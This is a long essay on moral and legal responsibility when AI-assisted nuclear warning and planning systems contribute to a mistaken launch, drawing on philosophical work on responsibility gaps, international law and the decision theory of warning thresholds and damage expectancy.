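Resolution 80/23 demands human control "pending the total elimination" of nuclear weapons and adds that reducing risk is no substitute for disarmament. All six countries that proposed it have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, so they evidently see no contradiction in regulating weapons they want to eliminate. Defenders of deterrence can also accept human control, because a mistaken launch would endanger the citizens they want to protect.

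Both sides can also accept limits on how a state plans to use its weapons. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States told the Court that the law of armed conflict applies to nuclear weapons. Military lawyers and planners therefore have a duty to examine the expected civilian deaths from every prepared strike, even if abolitionists expect almost none to pass. An abolitionist could also accept, as a minimum, what the political scientist Joseph Nye, a defender of deterrence, asked of governments in *Nuclear Ethics* (1986). He asked them to minimise harm to innocent people, never to treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons, to lower the risk of war in the near term and to rely less on the weapons over time.

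They disagree more about timing. Roberts recognises a duty to create the conditions for safe elimination, which allows for waiting until rivals are less threatening. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, argues that rising tensions make disarmament more urgent. The Court's sixth answer supports Lamola at least on the need to negotiate, since the judges described an obligation to reach a result, not merely to hold talks. Yet the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor.

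In the invented case, both sides would fault the military because the officers who needed the engineer's report on the gap-filling feature had not read it. A defender of deterrence would want to repair the warning system and keep the missiles. An abolitionist would reply that no one can count on finding every such fault before a crisis.

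## Who is responsible when AI advice leads to a wrongful launch

The investigators in the invented case found that everyone had followed procedure, yet several hundred thousand people died in a launch responding to an attack that was not happening. Some philosophers think that nobody may deserve blame for a disaster like this. They call this a responsibility gap, where a machine contributes to a wrong and it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

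### The responsibility-gap argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004 for machines that keep learning after people start to use them. Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in 2007. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, reconstructs their reasoning with the example of an autonomous drone. Its commander orders it to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs enemy soldiers who have signalled that they want to surrender. The argument works by elimination:

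1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over it.
2. The developers did not control the bombing, because the drone's behaviour depended partly on what it had learned.
3. The commander did not control it either, because the drone chose the target.
4. The drone is not responsible, because it is not a moral agent.
5. There are no other candidates, so nobody is responsible.
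6. If a soldier had chosen the target, the soldier would have been responsible.

The bombing is more troubling than a landslide because of the last step. Nobody is responsible for either, but a human being would normally have had to answer for the bombing. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong, because he thinks a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the killing.

Step 5 is easy to doubt because it leaves out the politicians and officials who put the drone into service. Himmelreich mainly disputes step 3.

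### What changes when a person gives the order

According to Himmelreich, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order that would bring it about and the outcome would not happen without that order. Both conditions must hold across all relevantly similar situations, so a lucky coincidence does not count.

The president in the invented case passes this test. The missiles launched because the president ordered it, and they would otherwise have stayed in their silos. The argument from lack of control therefore fails for the strike itself.

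A defender of a responsibility gap can instead base the argument on what each person knew. The president believed that an attack was under way and had no practical way to learn otherwise. The officers relied on the same display, and the developers did not know that the system would fail on that day. All of them have an excuse if their ignorance was reasonable.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, describes a similar case on a smaller scale. A soldier orders a drone to fire at a man it has identified as a terrorist suspect, but a manufacturing fault has led it to the wrong man. The chapter treats the soldier as less responsible than one who shot the wrong man with a pistol, but still responsible to some extent.

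Older technology could have provided the same excuse. If a president had launched in October 1960 because radar signals had bounced off the moon, he too could have blamed his warning system. AI makes the excuse more plausible when its errors are harder to notice or trace.

Simpson argues in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* that AI advice can remove blame from the person who decides. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo shocked expert commentators with a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The program estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played the move, but the move later seemed to have won the game. Simpson expects military software to give similarly strange advice. A commander could not judge such advice on its merits, because it would contradict everything commanders had learned. They could only ask how reliable the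 system was in general, which is a matter for the people who tested and authorised it.

Simpson concludes that a commander who uses an authorised system as instructed deserves neither blame nor praise for how its advice turns out. He thinks this also applies to advice that a human might have given. Any blame moves to the institutions that approved the system.

This reasoning is more convincing for the fusion system than for the planning aid. Engineers could have tested the fusion system against real launches, so the president had some reason to trust it, but nobody could have tested whether the planning aid gives good advice in a nuclear war. The president therefore has a fairly good excuse for believing the warning but a much weaker one for accepting the ranking.

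### Control over the risk

Himmelreich's answer to the gap is that people can control a risk without controlling the particular harm that results. The drone's commander could not decide whether it would bomb those soldiers, but could have eliminated the risk of its bombing anyone by keeping it on the ground. Himmelreich thinks this is enough to make the commander partly responsible.

In the invented case, his answer is most useful for judging the officials who put the fusion system into service. They chose to make the president depend on software that might produce a false warning, although they did not choose the day it produced one.

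Himmelreich limits his claim to choices in which one option carries a risk of harm and the other does not. Choices between warning systems are rarely like this, and keeping the old equipment would also have risked false alarms. The officials could say that they had picked the safer system. They would find it harder to defend the display, because a label on the calculated radar track would have been easy to add and would have lowered the risk.

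*Future Warfare and Responsibility Management in the AI-based Military Decision-making Process* (Nalin and Tripodi, 2023) proposes that armed forces classify AI systems by technical, ethical and cultural criteria, so that commanders know which one suits a mission. Commanders who deliberately use a different system would be responsible for the harm it does. If they use the right one and it makes an unexpected error, others should treat the error as a human decision made in good faith.

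By that standard, much depends on whether the planning aid was suitable for advice on nuclear strikes. It clearly met only one of Lin's six conditions for less risky uses of AI, so the people who approved it could not easily claim it was suitable. The comparison to good faith also has a problem, because a doctor can prescribe the wrong drug in good faith and still be negligent for not having read the patient's notes.

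### Accepting responsibility in advance

The United States Army tells its commanders that they are responsible for everything their command "does or fails to do". This is a form of role responsibility, which does not by itself make a commander blameworthy.

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard think taking responsibility requires more than holding an official role. According to Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind*, they propose that armed forces use an autonomous weapon only if people knowingly and willingly accept responsibility beforehand for whatever it does, including things nobody could have predicted. They call this a "moral gambit". The people who accept responsibility must understand the system, and the institution must investigate mistakes and offer redress.

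They would allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, because with lethal ones a person would be gambling with other people's lives. Their proposal therefore does not permit the gambit for a nuclear planning aid, even though the aid is not itself a weapon. A government could still adopt part of the idea by requiring a named official to sign for each system that informs the president. The official would then have a strong personal reason to read the test reports.

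A signature accepting responsibility would not automatically make the official blameworthy. Someone who promises to take the blame for an earthquake is not at fault for it. Accepting responsibility makes more sense when the official can also inspect the system, demand changes and refuse to approve it.

Chomanski doubts that armed forces would enforce such promises. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children. The Pentagon admitted that the strike was a tragic mistake but punished no one involved. Chomanski argues that this fits a pattern, because military justice relies on commanders to pursue cases that may raise questions about their own judgement.

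The Pentagon's investigation found no violation of the law, so the lack of punishment does not by itself prove that anyone escaped punishment they deserved. Some of those involved may have had a real excuse. But the case supports Chomanski's main point, because an official who has signed for a system risks little if their own institution decides whether they face consequences.

In *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, Sienknecht proposes giving a separate AI oversight body a role in decisions about the use of force, so that others can attribute proxy responsibility to individuals. Proxy responsibility means that one actor takes responsibility for the decisions of another actor, or of a machine, that cannot bear it.

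Such an oversight body could have made a difference in the invented case if it had received every test report and been able to stop the system's use. Without the power to stop it, the body's members would just be the people the government blamed after a disaster. Their responsibility would also have to add to the president's rather than reduce it, or the president could use the body's approval of the software as another excuse.

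### Whether there is a gap at all

The Cambridge chapter denies that a lack of control creates a gap in responsibility. It compares the user of an autonomous system to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control of the car during the seizure, but knew about the risk and chose to drive. The chapter holds the driver responsible because people who knowingly take a risk are responsible for the consequences.

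According to the chapter, there may still be a responsibility gap if nobody could have foreseen the consequences. Whether a false warning counts as foreseeable depends on how specifically one describes it. Hardly anyone could have predicted that missing radar data would coincide with a misjudged salvo during a regional war. But false alarms are among the best-known dangers of nuclear command, and every official in the case could have foreseen that the system might raise one.

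Describing a foreseeable harm in general terms can also lead us to blame people who are not at fault. Every driver knows that driving may kill someone, yet people do not usually blame a careful driver for an unavoidable accident. Foreseeing a kind of harm gives people a duty to take precautions, and whether they are to blame depends partly on whether those precautions were good enough.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Kiener thinks it would be disrespectful for the driver to dismiss the death as bad luck. The driver owes the parents an explanation, even if he can only say that he did his best and failed.

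Under what Kiener calls strict moral answerability, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, whether or not they were at fault. Many people usually meet both conditions when AI causes harm, so he sees an abundance of responsibility where others see a gap.

On Kiener's view, "everyone followed procedure" would be only the start of an explanation in the invented case, and the president, the officers and the engineers would each have to give their part of it. A critic can object that this changes the subject, since Kiener defines responsibility as answerability and Sparrow's supporters are often looking for someone to blame. Even many sincere explanations would not close what the philosopher John Danaher calls a "retribution gap", where people want to punish a wrongdoer and cannot find one.

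The disagreement would be sharpest if no engineer had noticed the gap-filling problem and the tests had been as thorough as anyone could reasonably ask. Simpson would accept that perhaps nobody was to blame, as long as the system's expected benefits justified the risk to innocent people. Kiener would still expect many people to answer for the deaths. A supporter of Sparrow would say that the government should not have used a system that could kill so many people without anyone being to blame.

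In the original version, an engineer had reported the problem, and the institution had two years to warn the officers who would use the system.

### The people in the invented case

The table applies the conditions of control and knowledge to each person or group.

| Who | What they controlled | What they knew | What they should have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | Whether to strike | The system was 97 per cent confident of an attack | Confident warnings can be false, and waiting was an option |
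| Advisers | What the president heard | The warning, the ranking and the main argument for striking | What the ranking took for granted |
| Warning officers | Whether to endorse the warning | Satellites and radar seemed to agree | Whether the two sources were independent |
| Launch crews | Very little, as two of the five crews were enough | The order was genuine | What their job might require of them |
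| Procurement officials | Whether to field the system, and on what terms | Possibly the contents of the test report | Officers on duty needed to read it |
| Developers | How the software filled gaps and displayed the result | A calculated track could replace missing radar data | It would look like independent confirmation |
| The state | Alert levels, training and testing | The contents of the report, but only in one part of the organisation | Fast launch plans leave little time to discover an error |

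The president had the most control and the least time, but some of the president's ignorance may have come from earlier choices. A president who had skipped briefings on how warning systems fail would be like a driver who never had the brakes checked, while one who had attended them and asked hard questions would deserve much less blame. Either way, the president accepted a ranking after three minutes, although no missile had landed and American submarines might well have survived a real attack.

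The STRATCOM commander could have pointed that out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that search engines influence what people see by putting information in a particular order. The planning aid did the same by listing a strike first and waiting second. A general who repeats such a list to the president without explaining its assumptions gives it more authority, and shares the blame if the president relies on it.

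The warning officers had a duty to compare two independent sources, but the display misled them about whether they had two. Automation bias may be a further excuse. They probably deserve little blame unless their training covered calculated tracks.

The launch crews deserve even less blame for the mistake about the warning, because nobody had shown them any evidence. But long before the crisis, they had agreed to fire on an order that came with no explanation. Anyone who thinks it is wrong to agree to that can blame them for it, whether or not the warning was true.

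Procurement officials may have the weakest excuse if they read the report and did not delay the system, change the display or send the report to every officer who would use the software. They were not working in a crisis, so they had more time than the president, and they had better information. Officials who installed automated retaliation would have even less excuse, because that system is meant to kill.

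The engineer who wrote the report did the most important thing an engineer could do. If the engineer later learned that nobody had acted on the warning, they might also have had a duty to complain to someone more senior. The managers who approved a display that showed calculated and measured tracks in the same way are easier to criticise.

### Many hands and convenient culprits

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of saying who is responsible for a result when many officials contribute to the decision. The Cambridge chapter illustrates the problem with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the designers had given the captain no warning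 light.

This is different from a responsibility gap, because several people were responsible for the ferry disaster and the difficulty was working out how much each had contributed. Investigators in the invented case would similarly have to find out who received the engineer's report, who approved the display and who planned the officers' training. AI could make this harder. American intelligence consists of 18 organisations, and Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, think that different ones will probably use their own AI systems. A sentence in the president's briefing could then have passed through several of these systems.

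One person's blame does not shrink because others are also to blame. If two guards both fall asleep, neither is half as blameworthy because the other slept too. So neither the president nor the procurement officials can reduce the other's blame by accepting all of it.

In practice, institutions often look for one culprit. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure in an automated system over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and in Elish's comparison the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

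Simpson does not use her term, but he describes an extreme example in which a sailor must hold down a button while a defence system shoots at 1,000 targets in five seconds. The sailor is in the loop, so the navy could hold the sailor liable for any mistake, but nobody could make an informed choice at that speed. Simpson calls this arrangement exploitative. The duty officers in the invented case are in a similar position, because the record shows their endorsement but not the design of the display.

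Leaders may also try to blame the software. Erskine and Miller warn that people increasingly mistake language models for human-like reasoners. Political and military leaders might then treat a model as an agent that can bear responsibility, and so let themselves "off the moral hook". The planning aid gave its reasons in fluent sentences, so a president could plausibly claim to have followed an expert's judgement. But blaming the planning aid would leave the victims with nobody to confront.

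### The companies that supply the models

The planning aid used a language model, and a private company may have built that model for many other purposes. Such a company could say that it did not foresee nuclear advice. This defence has become weaker since 2024, because several developers have deliberately sought defence work. Erskine and Miller list three agreements:

- In November 2024, Anthropic joined the data company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to offer its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies. Palantir said that this would "enable officials in their decision-making processes".
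- In the same month, Meta made its Llama models available for national security. Its partner Scale AI advertised a version for uses such as planning military operations.
- In December 2024, OpenAI and the defence company Anduril announced a partnership that included air defence and faster decisions under pressure.

A company that sells a model to help military officials make decisions can foresee that some of those decisions may be about going to war, but it may not be able to anticipate that a customer will connect the model to the black book of nuclear strike options.

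Companies can forbid particular uses in their terms, but Erskine and Miller describe how several have relaxed or bypassed such rules:

| Company | Earlier rule | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "military and warfare" uses | Dropped the general ban in January 2024, but kept one on developing or using weapons |
| Meta | No use of Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" | Kept the ban in its public policy, but let defence partners apply looser rules of their own |
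| Google | No AI for weapons, or that was likely to cause overall harm | Removed these commitments in February 2025 |

Under OpenAI's narrower rule, a customer could argue that a program that ranks nuclear strikes does not "use" a weapon because it does not fire anything. Enforcement is also difficult because a company may not be able to see what an agency does with its model on a classified network. A company that knows this when it signs the contract can hardly rely on the ban as its excuse.

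The companies also offer a moral justification. Google referred to a global competition for leadership in AI, and Anduril warned that countries not committed to freedom and democracy might otherwise gain the advantage. Erskine and Miller reply that these companies help create the race they describe and profit from it. This does not refute the justification, because if a careful developer withdrew, the Pentagon might well buy a worse model from a careless one. But the argument only justifies a developer that really is more careful, for example one that tests how its model behaves as a military adviser and tells the customer where it fails.

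### Moral blame and legal liability

Lawyers use "command responsibility" more narrowly than the Army does. In international criminal law, commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they had effective control over the subordinates, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them.

The doctrine does not fit the invented case well. Software cannot commit a crime, and the warning officers did not commit one by believing their display. The president gave the order personally, so a prosecutor would have to charge the president directly.

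Prosecuting a president for a wrongful launch would be difficult. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. A president who expected to prevent further launches against American cities could deny knowing that the harm would be clearly excessive. The United States has also not joined the treaty. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts.

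An American tribunal at Nuremberg judged a comparable mistake in 1948. The German general Lothar Rendulic had ordered the destruction of Finnmark, in northern Norway, because he wrongly believed Soviet troops were about to pursue him there. The judges acquitted him on that charge because they assessed his decision by the facts as they appeared to him at the time. A president who launched because of a convincing false warning could make the same argument.

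IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that the law already has doctrines for people who direct the acts of others towards bad ends, and suggests that these could fill gaps in responsibility for robots. They would help hold a general responsible for using software to disguise a deliberate massacre, but they are less useful when nobody involved intended one.

A state can be liable even if no individual is. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for breaches of international law by its officials and soldiers, and owes full reparation for them. A claimant does not need to identify the official at fault, unless the rule that was breached requires fault. This avoids much of the problem of many hands.

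The claimant would still have to show that the strike broke the law. Erskine and Miller describe work by the lawyer Ashley Deeks on how much care a state must take to avoid liability if an autonomous system starts a war by mistake. Her scenarios concern machines that act without a human order, but the same question arises when AI advice misleads a president. An unread test report would be good evidence that the United States had not taken enough care.

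States can also pay compensation without admitting that they broke the law. In July 1988, the crew of an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay the families of the Iranian victims $61.8 million, but did not accept legal liability. Such a payment may help the families, but the money comes from taxpayers, and no official has to admit a mistake.

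### Accountability after a nuclear war

If the adversary responded to the American strike with its own missiles, the courts and officials who might hold anyone to account could be gone. A president who launched recklessly would be just as morally blameworthy if nobody survived, but accountability requires somebody who can demand an explanation and impose a consequence.

According to the Cambridge chapter, holding people responsible serves to prevent the same wrong from happening again and to affirm the worth of the victims. The chapter argues that a society can do both without punishing anyone, since engineers can repair a system and a funeral can honour the dead. After a large nuclear war, however, there might be no engineers to repair the warning system and too few people to bury the dead.

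The prospect of punishment also does little to restrain a leader who thinks the country is about to be destroyed. It could have more influence on procurement officials and developers, who make their choices in peacetime and have careers to lose. For them, the most useful form of accountability would probably be an independent inquiry after every serious false alarm, even those that ended harmlessly, because the software can then still be changed before anyone dies.

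Even a limited war could leave investigators without the evidence they need. According to Erskine and Miller, the scholar Sarah Logan observes that governments normally produce documents when they discuss going to war, and that the use of AI may leave uncertainty in place of some of those documents. She suggests borrowing rules of evidence from international criminal law to assign accountability when records are missing. The fusion system could help by storing every track and marking which ones it had calculated, as long as a copy survived outside the likely targets.

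Kiener thinks the people harmed have a right to demand an explanation. In the hypothetical case, most of them are citizens of an enemy state, and the evidence is in classified American files.

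## How value judgements enter warning thresholds and war plans

The officials who approved the fusion system in the invented case had to decide how much evidence should trigger an alert. The right level depends on how much worse a false alarm would be than a missed attack, so setting it requires a value judgement, though it may look technical. Any alert level implies such a judgement, even if nobody discussed it. War plans also contain value judgements, in their damage goals and in the effects that planners choose to count.

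### The threshold for acting on a warning

*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) describes two serious mistakes a president can make after receiving a warning: launching when the warning is false, or failing to launch when it is real. Let F be the loss from the first mistake and M the loss from the second, each measured relative to the right choice in the same situation. M therefore counts only the harm that a prompt launch would have prevented, and excludes deaths that the attack would have caused whatever the president did.

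If the probability of a real attack is p, the expected losses are:

- (1 − p) × F for launching, which is a mistake only if the warning is false;
- p × M for holding back, which is a mistake only if the attack is real.

Launching has the lower expected loss when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M. Adding p × F to both sides gives F < p × (F + M), so the president should launch only if:

p > F / (F + M)

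If F equals M, the threshold is 50 per cent. If F is a hundred times M, the threshold is 100/101, or about 99 per cent. The rule assumes that the aim is to minimise expected loss, and it leaves open whether such numbers can represent moral considerations.

An example with invented numbers shows how p behaves. Suppose the chance that an attack is under way during any one sensor check is 1 in 100,000. The sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 checks when there is no attack. In 10 million checks, there would be 100 real attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. When it reports an attack, the probability that the attack is real is therefore only about 1 per cent.

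A second, independent sensor of the same quality would confirm 98 of those 99 real attacks but only about 10 of the 10,000 false alarms. When both sensors report an attack, the probability rises to 98 in 108, or about 91 per cent. On this same evidence, the advice under the rule is to launch if F equals M but to hold if F is a hundred times M. The advice changes when F is about ten times M.

*Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* gives the rule in another form, using the ratio of how likely a signal is during an attack to how likely it is otherwise. In its example, two sensors are about 980,000 times more likely to both report an attack when one is happening than when none is. A launch requires a ratio of about 100,000 if F equals M, and about 10 million if F is a hundred times M. An engineer who sets an alarm to sound at a fixed ratio has in effect chosen a combination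 of how likely an attack is and how bad each mistake would be.

*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that the probabilities themselves may be "fuzzy" because there is so little evidence for estimating them. If each sensor's actual false-alarm rate were 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000, the 91 per cent would fall to 71 per cent.

### Sensors that share a fault

The 91 per cent also assumes that whatever fools one sensor has no effect on the other. If some false alarms have a cause that fools both, the figure falls quickly:

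| Share of the first sensor's false alarms with a cause that also fools the second | Probability of a real attack when both report one |
|---|---|
| None | 91 per cent |
| 1 in 100 | 47 per cent |
| 1 in 10 | 9 per cent |
| All | 1 per cent |

If F equals M, a shared fault that caused just 1 in 100 false alarms would change the advice from launch to hold. An enemy could also create such a fault deliberately. Falcone and colleagues consider an attacker who feeds convincing false data into several warning systems at once.

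In the invented case, the calculated radar track repeated the satellites' error. If the initial chance of an attack was about 1 in 30,000, two independent reports from sensors like those in the example would produce the 97 per cent on the display. If the software had correctly counted the two tracks as one report, it would have shown about 3 per cent. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) treats such dependencies as a mathematical difficulty for analysts deciding when to issue a warning. Leaving the dependency out had the same effect as caring much less about a mistaken launch, though the engineers may have thought of it as a technical simplification.

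### Whose deaths set the threshold

F and M also depend on whose deaths count. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a strike on the adversary's missile bases would kill 300,000 people there whether or not the warning was true. If the warning was true, the strike would save 1 million Americans by destroying missiles the adversary had held back. M is then 1 million minus the weight given to the 300,000 foreign deaths.

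| What the figures count | F | M | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| American deaths only, with no counterattack | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 per cent |
| The same, but each foreign death counts as a tenth of an American one | 30,000 | 970,000 | 3 per cent |
| The same, but all deaths count equally | 300,000 | 700,000 | 30 per cent |
| All deaths equally, plus a counterattack that kills 9 million Americans after a mistaken launch | 9,300,000 | 700,000 | 93 per cent |

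At 91 per cent, the president would launch on the first three sets of figures but not on the last. On the first set, even one sensor's 1 per cent would be enough to justify a launch. If the strike could save only 200,000 Americans and all deaths counted equally, M would be negative, so no warning, however certain, would justify a launch.

Governments seldom say how much weight they give to foreign lives. The psychologist Paul Slovic (2023) argues that people's decisions can reveal different values from the ones they express. People need to justify their decisions, so they favour whatever is easiest to defend, which for governments is national security. In his account, strongly held humanitarian values tend to weaken or collapse when they conflict with national security. A model that estimated F and M from officials' past decisions might therefore give foreign civilians less weight than the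 same officials would endorse if asked.

M also depends on policy. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* argues that the United States would retaliate after a genuine attack anyway, so the option of launching before impact makes nuclear use more likely only when the warning is false. On that argument, M is small. It would be larger if waiting meant losing most of the missiles, or if the president might die before giving an order.

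Falcone and colleagues support a policy they call "decide under attack", which would reduce M. They credit it to James Winnefeld, a retired admiral. The president could order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proved false. The order would remain in force if the president died, so less would be lost by waiting and the threshold for an immediate launch would rise. But an enemy might fake an attack and then cut the communications needed to cancel the strike.

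In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) examined four response policies, including launch on impact and launch under attack, and found that the choice among them depends partly on how reliable the warning is. Under the threshold rule, the policy also determines how reliable the warning needs to be.

### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that it forces scientists to make ethical decisions:

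1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be.

Wavell quotes two of Rudner's examples. People should demand a high degree of confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient. They can accept on weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a broken buckle does little harm.

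Jeffrey (1956) rejected the first step, arguing that scientists as such neither accept nor reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. On this view, the fusion system should output a probability, and the president should supply F and M.

That division of labour is attractive because it leaves the value judgement with an accountable person. But Rudner anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. In the invented case, the president received a figure of 97 per cent only because engineers had accepted that a calculated track was good enough to count as radar data.

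Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, extends Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research. She argues that scientists should consider the consequences of error when they choose methods, describe their data and interpret the results. Her examples come from studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Calling a borderline slide cancerous may lead to stricter regulation than necessary, while calling it not cancerous may leave people exposed to a dangerous chemical. The pathologists settle many such cases before anyone calculates the probability that dioxins cause cancer.

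Warning officers also have to settle borderline cases. Falcone and colleagues imagine a sergeant in 2028 who has less than two minutes to evaluate and report a warning, and whose new software no longer lets him see the raw data. They explain that the White House receives an alert when the data indicate a threat with "medium or high confidence". Somebody has to decide where medium confidence begins. If the threshold is too low, presidents will face many false alarms, and if it is too high, a president may learn of a real attack too late.

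A critic of Rudner could accept all this and still worry that an analyst who thinks a strike would be disastrous might report a lower probability than the evidence supports. The president would then be deciding on the basis of the analyst's politics. Inductive risk does not justify that, because it concerns how much evidence to require. Officials can set that requirement openly before a crisis and apply it to every warning.

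### McNamara's "assured destruction"

In the 1960s, US defense secretary Robert McNamara judged the size of the American nuclear force by its capacity for "assured destruction", meaning its ability to destroy a set share of the Soviet population and industry after absorbing a Soviet first strike. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), he first set that share at 25 to 30 per cent of the population and two-thirds of industry, and later lowered it to 20 to 25 per cent of the population and half of industry.

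The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the policy draws on a book by Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office. They described the shares as a "judgment" by McNamara that the president, Congress and apparently the public had accepted. Their office estimated what different numbers of warheads would do:

| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
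|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 per cent (about 37 million people) | 59 per cent |
| 200 | 21 per cent | 72 per cent |

The first hundred warheads were enough to meet the lower goal for industry. Only the goal for deaths required more, and the second hundred would have killed roughly another 15 million people. The analysts found that beyond that point, the extra destruction was small compared with its cost. That is a good reason to stop buying warheads, but it does not show how many deaths would have deterred the Soviet leaders.

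Assured destruction makes foreign deaths part of the goal, whereas the threshold rule counts them as a loss. A synopsis in the Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* describes the aim as a clear ability to destroy an attacker "as a viable society". A program that ranked options by this measure would, by design, rank strikes higher if they killed more civilians.

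In McNamara's defence, he used the measure to decide how many weapons to buy, and its purpose was to prevent a war. It may also have helped him resist demands for a larger missile force. Arms Control Wonk quotes McGeorge Bundy, the former national security adviser, who recalled that the Air Force wanted between 2,400 and 10,000 Minuteman missiles. Bundy thought that McNamara settled on 1,000 because Congress would find that number acceptably large, and that he could not have shown that strategy required it. On this account, the number was partly a political bargain, which the measure's precise percentages did not reflect.

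### Damage expectancy

For individual targets, planners use a measure called damage expectancy. GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (1991), a fact sheet by Congress's auditors, describes it as one way to judge the effects of carrying out the SIOP. In simplified form, the calculation is:

damage expectancy = probability that the weapon arrives × probability that it then does the required damage

Arrival depends on whether the weapon works and whether it gets past any defences. Suppose, with invented figures, that a missile works 90 per cent of the time, then gets past defences 95 per cent of the time, and then does the required damage 90 per cent of the time. Multiplying these gives a damage expectancy of 77 per cent. A second missile raises it to 95 per cent, as long as the two do not fail for the same reason. If the plan requires 90 per cent, planners will assign both missiles to the target.

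The demand for 90 per cent is a value judgement. So is the definition of the required damage, since a base that cannot launch for a week may be as good as a destroyed one. The formula does not include the people who live near the target, although the second warhead may kill many of them. Lawyers and planners can estimate those deaths separately and reject the strike, but a program told only to maximise damage expectancy would treat a base beside a town the same as a base in a desert.

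The estimates of civilian harm also have gaps. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), the second part of a study that Congress ordered, examined the models the Defense Threat Reduction Agency uses to estimate the effects of nuclear weapons for the Pentagon. The models concentrate on immediate effects and military objectives. They include some estimates of civilian casualties from blast and heat, but leave out political, economic and social consequences.

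Cold War planners made similar omissions. They generally did not regard injuries from broken glass as militarily significant, so nobody modelled them well, even though glass in Hiroshima and Nagasaki broke over an area nearly 16 times as large as the area of serious structural damage.

The agency's modellers told the committee that nobody had asked them to fill the gaps it had identified, except those concerning the effects of electromagnetic pulses. Without a formal requirement, they could not easily justify the work. The committee also learned that the Pentagon requires a written estimate of collateral damage before it uses conventional weapons, and that the requirement for nuclear weapons is narrower. A model that leaves out a harm, such as a flooded hospital or a collapsed economy, gives the same answer as one that assigns it a value of zero, though probably no official ever decided that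 such harms don't matter.

### How values enter a trained system

In a rules-based program, an inspector can at least find the line of code that sets a threshold. Value judgements enter systems that learn from data at several stages of development, and engineers may write few of them down.

Value judgements first enter a classifier through the labels on its training examples, because somebody has to decide which labels exist. If the only choices are "attack" and "no attack", a large conventional salvo against a regional target does not clearly fit either, and the people labelling it face the same kind of choice as Douglas's pathologists. The simulated attacks in the training data also depend on what intelligence agencies believe about an adversary's missiles. Falcone and colleagues warn that a system trained too narrowly on known Russian and Chinese weapons might misread a new North Korean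 one.

The mix of training examples also affects the score. Engineers often include a far higher share of rare events than occurs in reality, because a network trained on very few attacks may fail to detect them. If half the training examples are attacks, the classifier will score situations as if half of them were attacks. In the earlier example, a report from one sensor would then produce a score of 99.9 per cent, when the true probability is about 1 per cent. Engineers can correct the score, but they need an estimate of how often real attacks occur.

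During training, a loss function supplies the numbers that tell a model how bad each kind of error or outcome is. The software adjusts the network to make the total loss as small as possible. Engineers who want to avoid missed attacks can multiply the penalty for them by a weight, w. With the usual loss function for classifiers, a well-trained network will then report:

reported odds = w × true odds

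The odds are the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack. If the odds are multiplied by a weight of 10, a true probability of 76 per cent appears on the display as 97 per cent. With a weight of 100, a true probability of 24 per cent also appears as 97 per cent. A president who then considers how terrible it would be to miss an attack counts that concern twice, because the engineers have already built it into the displayed probability.

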